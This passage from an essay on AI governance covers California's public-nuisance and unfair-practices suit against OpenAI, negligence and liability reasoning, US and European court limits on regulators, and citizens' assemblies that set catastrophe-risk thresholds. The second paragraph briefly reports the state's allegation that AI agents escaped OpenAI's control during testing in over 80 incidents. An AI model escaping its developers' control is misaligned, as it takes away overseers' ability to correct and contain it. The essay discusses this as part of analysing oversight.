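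California is suing OpenAI under general laws that don't mention AI. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

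According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case proceeds, a judge can order the company to hand over documents and punish it for refusing, which an evaluator such as METR cannot do.

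The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. But judges have some freedom in how they count violations. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, California courts counted roughly 240,000 violations and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could still matter more than the penalties.

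### Could lawsuits prevent the accident?

The threat of a lawsuit can prevent harm if it makes carelessness expensive. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would prevent the accident in the invented case. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year at the highest estimate and $100 million at the lowest. Omitting the safeguard would be negligent on the first figure but reasonable on the second, so a court would have to decide which experts to believe, just as a regulator would.

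Strict liability avoids this argument by making a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. But no company could pay $10 trillion for a million deaths. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so even at the highest estimate its own expected loss is only $500 million a year. It would save money by omitting the $2 billion safeguard, although the safeguard would spare everyone else far larger losses.

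Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms that the state blames on ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability might make executives more careful because it puts their own money at stake, but no individual could pay for a million deaths either.

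Liability is better suited to break-ins and other harms that companies can afford to pay for and that happen often enough for companies to learn from them. Even then, judges may be reluctant to extend old laws to new harms. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it thought the legislature should make that kind of policy.

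### Can a court make a government act?

A court can also act before a disaster by ordering a government to protect people. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who argued that Switzerland's climate policy left them exposed to dangerous heatwaves. The judges found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. It had missed an earlier target for cutting emissions and hadn't adequately quantified how much more it could emit. The judges gave governments little freedom over whether to pursue adequate climate targets but a lot of freedom over how to meet them.

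By analogy, judges could find that a government had failed to protect its people if it let AI companies choose their own risk thresholds. They could order the government to set a limit and explain how it would enforce that limit, without choosing the limit themselves. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the right to life to dangerous sites. In 2004 it ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger about two years before the explosion.

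But judges in climate cases could rely on figures from international science and agreements, and there is no comparable figure for AI risk. The Dutch Supreme Court used such a figure in 2019 when it upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Swiss case also shows how hard it is to apply the law of individual rights to a danger that many people share. The judges allowed only the association's complaint. They rejected the complaints of four women who had applied individually, because the women hadn't shown that climate change affected them severely enough.

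Both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the judges had overreached and that Switzerland was already doing enough. The government agreed that the country met the ruling's requirements and criticised the Court for letting associations sue, but it didn't withdraw from the human rights convention. The Court can't force a government to obey. A committee of member governments supervises compliance, and in March 2025 it asked Switzerland for more information.

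Voters had helped create the gap that the judges criticised. In 2021, 51.6% of them rejected a law to cut emissions further, although two years later 59% approved a goal of net zero emissions by 2050. A choice democrat could reasonably complain that the judges had penalised a country for the result of a fair vote. The complaint would be weaker against an order to set some limit on AI risk where none exists. If companies now choose the limits, such an order could give voters more control, because it would require their representatives to make a decision they had avoided.

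Americans can't expect much help of this kind from federal courts. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally doesn't require the government to protect people from private violence. In 2020 an appeals court dismissed a climate case brought by 21 young people, because it thought judges couldn't design or supervise a national plan to cut emissions.

### What would courts leave of an insulated regulator?

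American judges would have much more influence over an AI regulator if Congress created one, because companies would challenge its decisions in court.

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose Congress lets a regulator block any model that poses an "unreasonable risk". The regulator counts the total risk from AI, while the model's developer says only the risk its model adds should count. Before 2024, the regulator would probably have won if both readings were reasonable. Now a judge would choose the better one, and that choice may determine whether the model passes. Congress could prevent this by specifying which risk counts or by explicitly letting the regulator decide.

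Judges still defer to agencies on many scientific questions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A regulator that used the highest estimate in the invented case, and gave good reasons, might therefore win. But in 1980 the Court threw out a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency hadn't first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of death clearly wasn't significant and that a 1 in 1,000 chance might well be, which left officials to choose a level within that millionfold range.

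The law on how much power Congress may delegate is more permissive. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court hasn't struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. In 2001 it upheld an instruction to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", wording that Tucker considers too vague, and in 2025 it reaffirmed the "intelligible principle" test. A mandate to prevent unreasonable AI risk would probably pass. Congress would still be wise to state plainly that the regulator can block a release, because judges are reluctant to find such a major power in vague language.

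European Union law is stricter in one respect, because the Court of Justice has held that independent agencies may make binding decisions only within precise limits that judges can review. An independent European AI agency would therefore be less open to legal challenge if it applied a stated threshold than if it decided for itself how much risk was acceptable.

Protecting an American regulator from dismissal would be much harder. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority relied partly on an argument that many choice democrats would like, that officials should depend on the president, and the president on the people, so that voters know whom to blame. The majority also denied that protecting commissioners from the president leads to a "promised land of technocratic governance", reasoning that it often just makes them more dependent on Congress.

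Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that stability and impartiality matter as well as accountability to the president, and that elected politicians were better placed than judges to balance these values. A choice democrat could agree with her, because an elected Congress had chosen to protect the commissioners, presidents had accepted the arrangement for decades, and six unelected judges overruled that choice in the name of accountability to voters.

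The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five of the nine justices upheld its governors' protection because they saw the Fed as a successor to the national banks that early Congresses created. Courts may look for similar founding-era precedents when they consider other agencies, and an AI regulator would struggle to find one.

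Congress might still be able to protect a weaker body. The *Slaughter* opinion treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing companies as executive powers, but distinguishes them from conducting investigations and informing Congress. An AI evaluation board that published reports and gave no orders might therefore keep its independence. The table shows what the two rulings suggest about different kinds of AI body.

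| What the body could do | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal at will? |
|---|---|
| **Block releases or issue binding safety rules** | Very probably not |
| **Sue companies for breaking safety rules** | Very probably not |
| **Investigate and report to Congress** | Perhaps |

*Slaughter* could also make delegation harder to undo. The Congressional Research Service notes Justice Gorsuch's warning that a president would probably veto a bill taking power from agencies he now controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to pass it. Anyone who accepts an AI regulator because elected legislators can abolish it should therefore want its powers to expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them.

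### Courts or agencies?

Courts and agencies have different strengths, and some of an agency's strengths depend on the powers that a legislature gives it.

| | Courts | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Can compel testimony and let each side question the other's witnesses, but mostly see what the parties bring | Can demand test results from every company before release, if the law allows it |
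| **Speed** | Can issue emergency orders within days, but full cases often take years | Can act within hours if the rules are ready, but new rules often take years |
| **Expertise** | Judges are usually generalists who rely on expert witnesses | Can employ specialists, though companies may pay them more |
| **Accountability** | Must hear both sides and usually give reasons; higher courts can reverse them | Answer to elected politicians and the courts |

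Agencies are better suited than courts to preventing accidents. California sued OpenAI almost four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit but slow for an industry that releases several new models a year. Resolving a lawsuit can take much longer. Local governments in California sued paint companies over lead in 2000 and didn't settle until 2019. An agency can also look at the whole industry. A court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors, so twenty companies could each create a small risk without any judge considering the total.

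The case for courts is strongest when an agency doesn't want to act, or acts in secret. Regulators who hope to work for AI companies may overlook the companies' mistakes, but people those companies have harmed have a strong reason to expose them. Judges can also make officials disclose and defend their decisions. The Trump administration hasn't published its framework for testing AI models, and a court may be the only institution that can make the administration release it before the next election.

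Voters also sometimes have influence over what happens in court. Californians elect their attorney general, and their trial judges face election every six years. If the legislature dislikes the result, it can change the laws that Bonta is using. Voters would find it much harder to change a constitutional ruling such as *Slaughter*, because that would take an amendment or a different majority of justices.

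Judges are experienced at checking whether officials followed the law, considered the evidence and gave reasons. They have no special skill at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe or deciding how much risk to accept. If the regulator in the invented case approved the release but didn't say what level of risk it had accepted, a judge could send the decision back without knowing whether the right limit was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

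## Can citizens set the limits and experts apply them?

If a judge sends the release back because the regulator never stated a limit, someone still has to choose one. Several philosophers and campaigners think citizens should set such limits and experts should apply them.

### Ends and means

Thomas Christiano defends citizens' equal say in politics but accepts that they can't master every technical question. He would have citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, quotes him defining these aims as "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values". Deciding how much danger to accept for $50 billion a year is such a trade-off, so Christiano would presumably let citizens set the threshold.

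Citizens would mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civil society groups had prepared, and rely on a chain of people to tell them whether policy served those aims. An evaluator can explain a safety test to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator or journalist, who explains it to voters. The message can change on the way, so METR's guarded agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk could easily reach voters as news that experts think AI is safe.

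Elizabeth Anderson divides the work in a similar way. In her view, citizens decide whether pollution is a public problem, but they could only want a policy that actually does "reduce pollution to acceptable levels at an acceptable cost". Someone still has to decide what levels and cost are acceptable.

Horn doubts that experts would limit themselves to choosing how to achieve citizens' goals. If people wanted cooler public buildings, for example, environmental scientists might decide that people's views about what matters to them also need "expert correction". Horn expects that experts would not hesitate to correct voters who took no interest in something crucial to their survival.

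His objection is strongest against a panel whose job is to make people better off, because such a panel can treat an aim it thinks foolish as an obstacle to that job. A panel that only checks whether a risk is below 1 in 10,000 has less room to correct people's aims, although it can still make the limit stricter or looser by how it treats doubtful evidence. Christiano also lets experts filter out aims that conflict with science. That seems harmless if citizens demand a model with no risk at all, but it is more worrying if the experts dismiss a year's delay as unrealistic based on a political prediction that a rival will release first.

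### Options instead of orders

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey (not the Jeffrey of the polio vaccine example) would give experts more authority than Christiano does but restrict the kind of orders they can issue. Her *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* defends rule by "specialized institutions", whose members know things that citizens and politicians couldn't work out for themselves. These institutions could issue binding orders within their own field, and their authority would come from their expertise rather than from elected officials. For example, a disaster agency's powers could begin automatically when the national weather service declared an emergency.

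Estlund would ask what gives these experts authority over citizens. Anne Jeffrey replies that coercion is legitimate if it rests on good reasons that every qualified point of view could accept, and that experts are well placed to find such reasons. But she also sees a problem in requiring citizens to believe and obey the same institution, because they would have no reasonable way to object. They would be like students whose laboratory director cancels their experiment for reasons they can't follow. Some might refuse to comply, as happened during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Liberia, when people often ignored official health measures that conflicted with their religious and burial customs.

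Her solution is to have the institution offer several options, so that people with different values can each follow one without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. A climate body could cap everyone's emissions and let people choose how to cut them. An order to evacuate or pay a fine would not meet this requirement if some people who felt obliged to stay couldn't afford the fine.

This works well when people can choose separately, but in the invented case nobody can opt out of the risk alone. The panel would have to offer its options to a legislature or an assembly, which would choose for everyone. It might propose a full release, a release to 50 vetted laboratories, or a year's delay. Whoever drew up that list would have a lot of power. Anne Jeffrey also assumes that the public broadly agrees on who the experts are, which is more plausible for medicine than for AI risk.

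### Reasonable disagreement

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, designed a division of labour for the question of which beings can feel, on which experts may never agree. *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) covers octopuses, crabs and possible future AI systems, among other cases. Birch asks experts to identify "sentience candidates". A being qualifies if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. The experts only have to agree that a reasonable scientist could think a crab is sentient, not that it is.

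A citizens' panel then judges which precautions are proportionate. Its members ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, no more than is reasonably necessary, and consistent with their other commitments. Birch gives this job to citizens because the answers depend on values, and scientists have no special authority over those.

In the invented case, the experts would report their range of estimates without averaging them. If restricting the model to 50 laboratories cut the risk a hundredfold, even the highest estimate, 1 in 1,000, would fall to 1 in 100,000. Citizens could then agree that the restriction was adequate without agreeing on a probability. If every precaution looked inadequate on the highest estimate and excessive on the lowest, citizens would have the much harder job of deciding how much weight to give the most worried experts.

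### Who questions the experts?

Citizens who set a limit also need a way to check whether the experts are applying it properly. In *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, Moore (2020) describes how politicians, small groups of citizens and campaigners can each do part of this checking.

Elected politicians can supervise experts on voters' behalf. Voters then need to know only that something is wrong, not how to fix it. Alternatively, a small group of ordinary citizens can study the evidence and question the experts directly. Campaign groups can also develop their own expertise. AIDS activists changed how researchers ran drug trials, partly because the activists could threaten to stop cooperating. Critics of AI companies have less leverage because a company can train and release a model without their help.

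These methods can interfere with one another. Campaigners expose experts' mistakes, but they can also damage trust in a sound consensus. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often bar campaigners from becoming members so that well-organised interests don't dominate. An assembly on AI could let campaigners give evidence but not vote.

Moore notes that some theorists see a citizens' assembly as a "trust proxy" for people who have no time to study the issue themselves. Lafont calls this a shortcut. Members of an assembly change their minds as they learn, so people who stayed at home have no particular reason to expect to agree with the result. An assembly with the final say would therefore require the same blind deference as a panel of nine experts.

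### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would give experts and the public a veto each. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in place at least until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

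If only one condition is met, the prohibition stays. Suppose scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, but 60% of the public doesn't want it because it would take people's jobs. A choice democrat would be content with this result. An epistemic democrat might object if the public's opposition rested on a mistake. Now suppose 80% of the public wants superintelligence but scientists are divided about its safety. The doubting scientists then prevail over a large majority. A choice democrat could accept this only if voters had adopted the rule and could repeal it.

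The public's veto may not catch many of the scientists' mistakes. Suppose superintelligence is unsafe, and there is a 10% chance that scientists wrongly agree that it is safe and a 30% chance that the public wrongly supports it. If these mistakes were independent, both would happen only 3% of the time. But the public would probably listen to the scientists. If people always supported whatever scientists agreed was safe, both mistakes would happen 10% of the time, and the veto would add no protection. The better argument for the veto is that people may reasonably refuse superintelligence even if it is safe.

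The first condition requires a value judgment, because scientists who agree on the chance of disaster can still disagree about whether that chance is low enough to call safe. The statement also doesn't define "broad" or "strong", so someone would have to decide whether 70% of scientists and 55% of voters were enough.

### What AI assemblies have done

A citizens' assembly usually begins with a lottery. Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, says that assemblies and similar bodies have between 40 and 800 members, who often spend 40 hours or more on the issue and get paid for their time. Most people turn the invitation down. For Britain's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, received 1,748 replies and chose 110 people. They could balance the group by age, education and opinion about climate change, but they could choose only from people willing to spend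 weekends discussing it.

An assembly's size also affects how reliably it reflects the public's view. Suppose 55% of the public would support the release after studying it. Even a perfectly random assembly of 101 people would have about a 16% chance of containing a majority against the release, compared with less than 0.1% for an assembly of 1,001. But a larger assembly costs more and gives each member less time to question the experts.

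The table shows four exercises on AI.

| Exercise | People | Time | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019** | 36, in two juries | Five days | Helped a regulator write guidance |
| **Anthropic's principles for a chatbot, 2023** | About 1,000 Americans | About 34 online votes each | Shaped a research model and, in one clause, a released one |
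| **Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023** | 1,545, in four countries | Online group discussions | Advice to Meta |
| **Belgian panel on AI in Europe, 2024** | 60 | Three weekends | Report to politicians |

The British jurors showed that ordinary people can make careful trade-offs. Most preferred accuracy to an explanation when an AI system diagnosed strokes, but wanted an explanation when it chose job applicants. Majorities in Meta's forum accepted chatbots that seemed human as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot.

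Meta's forum was a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey people before and after they discuss an issue and question experts. Participants generally became more positive about AI. They may have learned something, or they may have responded to briefing material for an event that an AI company paid for. Deliberative polls on other subjects can also shift opinion a lot. In eight polls that Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84% on average. The companies then invested in wind power, so these polls also affected decisions.

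None of the four AI exercises asked people what chance of a catastrophe they would accept. A plan described in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* comes closer. The political scientist Baobao Zhang plans a public assembly on AI risk in the United States, in which experts write short memos and answer questions, and members recommend how the government should approach the risk. Members don't have to pass a test before they vote, but surveys before and after the assembly measure how much they have learned. The assembly can influence policy only through a public report.

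### When governments say no

A report by citizens can achieve little, as happened in France. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met for seven weekends to find fair ways to cut the country's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. They made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He then rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit, and his government weakened many others.

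People still disagree about how many proposals survived. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which recommends similar assemblies for AI, says more than 60% are now in policy. A 2021 count by the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10% unchanged. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its treatment of their proposals.

A choice democrat could defend the government on the grounds that millions of people had elected the president and parliament, while the assembly's 150 members were unelected. But on that view, Macron shouldn't have promised to submit their proposals unfiltered. Adopting only the popular proposals can also undo a compromise. For example, an AI assembly might accept a looser risk limit only because officials would get strong emergency powers, and a government could then adopt the limit without the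 powers.

Ireland handled the final step better by letting all voters decide on a citizens' assembly's recommendation. In 2017, after studying the issue at length, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed to a democratic process. The table applies the scale's levels to the invented case.

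| Level | What the democratic process does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | The company or government sets the limit |
| **1** | Advises | An assembly suggests a limit |
| **2** | Makes a decision that applies by default | The limit applies unless the government uses an agreed procedure to change or veto it |
| **3** | Makes a binding decision | Nobody can veto the limit |
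| **4** | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | Each new frontier model triggers an assembly |
| **5** | Also controls its own procedures | Assemblies help decide when and how to hold assemblies |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's and Meta's exercises at level 1. Macron's promise made the French convention sound like level 2 or 3, but it turned out to be level 1. A high level doesn't make a body democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which is level 4, but its members don't represent the company's users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, including whether members are representative and well informed. Binding a government to the decisions of a badly run assembly could be worse than ignoring them.

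They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the burden of sharing it. The hypothetical release meets all three conditions. They also mention safety thresholds for releasing new models as a plausible example.

### Trying it on the invented release

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would have citizens' assemblies say in advance how much risk society will bear and what officials may do in an emergency. After an emergency, an assembly would review whether the officials had acted legitimately. Assemblies wouldn't diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't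 experts make the decisions?* (2026) similarly recommends assemblies mainly for normative questions, but accepts that these can't be fully separated from technical ones.

Suppose Congress tries this a year before the company asks to release its model. An assembly of 101 people meets for six weekends. Each member writes down the highest yearly chance of a million-death accident they would accept from one model, and the middle answer, 1 in 10,000, becomes the proposed limit. The members also have to say what should happen if the experts disagree, and they decide that a panel of nine experts must block a model if more than two of them put its risk above the limit. To avoid the French problem, Congress has promised a recorded vote on the whole package within 60 days, and the package passes.

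When the company applies, four of the nine experts put the risk above 1 in 10,000, so the panel blocks the release. Citizens had already decided how the panel should treat disagreement, so its members didn't have to choose between two averages that would have led to opposite decisions. But under this rule, any three experts who dislike AI could block every model by exaggerating their estimates. Publishing each expert's estimate and reasons would make that harder, but not impossible.

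Whoever writes the assembly's question can also influence the answer. If the Commerce Department asks how to reduce risk "without slowing innovation", members may feel unable to propose a strict limit. If members can write down any number, the organisers can't leave a popular limit off the list. But the organisers would still be asking about one model at a time, which leaves out the total risk from all models. Ovadya describes a partial remedy from Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a small representative body chooses the questions and a larger one answers them.

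Experts can regain control of the agenda by screening the options. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans to select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. The council would choose from documents submitted by AI companies, research organisations and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would first check that none posed undue risks. If the center could exclude a document at that stage, the council would never vote on it.

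Experts can influence members by how they present the facts. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described one response as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described the same response as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it. Similarly, experts could describe the same risk as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million people, or as a 99.9% chance that no such accident will happen this year. Ivanković argues that Christiano's division of labour needs to take such effects into account, because experts could, without saying anything false, change the aims that citizens choose.

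The organisers could test for this by giving each half of the assembly a different description of the same risk. If the median limit was 1 in 1,000 in one half and 1 in 100,000 in the other, the wording probably had more effect than the members' values. The choice of witnesses also matters. Equality by Lot's *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes an organiser who found the choice of experts "highly significant", and recommends opposing briefs from advocates on each side. Under Frazier's plan, by contrast, AI experts in government and industry would prepare the training material. Critics of the industry should at least choose some of the witnesses.

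Secrecy is a smaller problem for setting the limit than for checking how experts apply it. Members can decide whether to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk without seeing a classified test. A later assembly that reviewed the panel's work would need to know why four experts thought the model was too dangerous, and the answer might help someone build a weapon. A few members, chosen by lot, could receive security clearance and tell the others whether the public summary was fair. But the government decides who gets clearance, so it could exclude the members most likely to criticise it.

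The assembly is also too slow to respond to an emergency, so Xiyue would have it set the bounds beforehand. It might let officials take a model offline for 72 hours without approval, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. In an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face, waiting for a judge at the start could waste much of the time officials have to respond. But no assembly can foresee every emergency. If thousands of people had already downloaded the model, officials couldn't take it offline, and the rules might not allow anything else that would work.

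Ordinary decisions can wait longer. A limit on the chance of a million deaths doesn't become outdated with each new model, the way a list of dangerous capabilities might. For questions that do change quickly, Ovadya suggests holding an assembly every month or quarter and settling the exact question just before it meets. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that AI companies' own models could be used to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. But few of those people would have heard experts disagree before they answered, and the survey would depend on the companies' own models.
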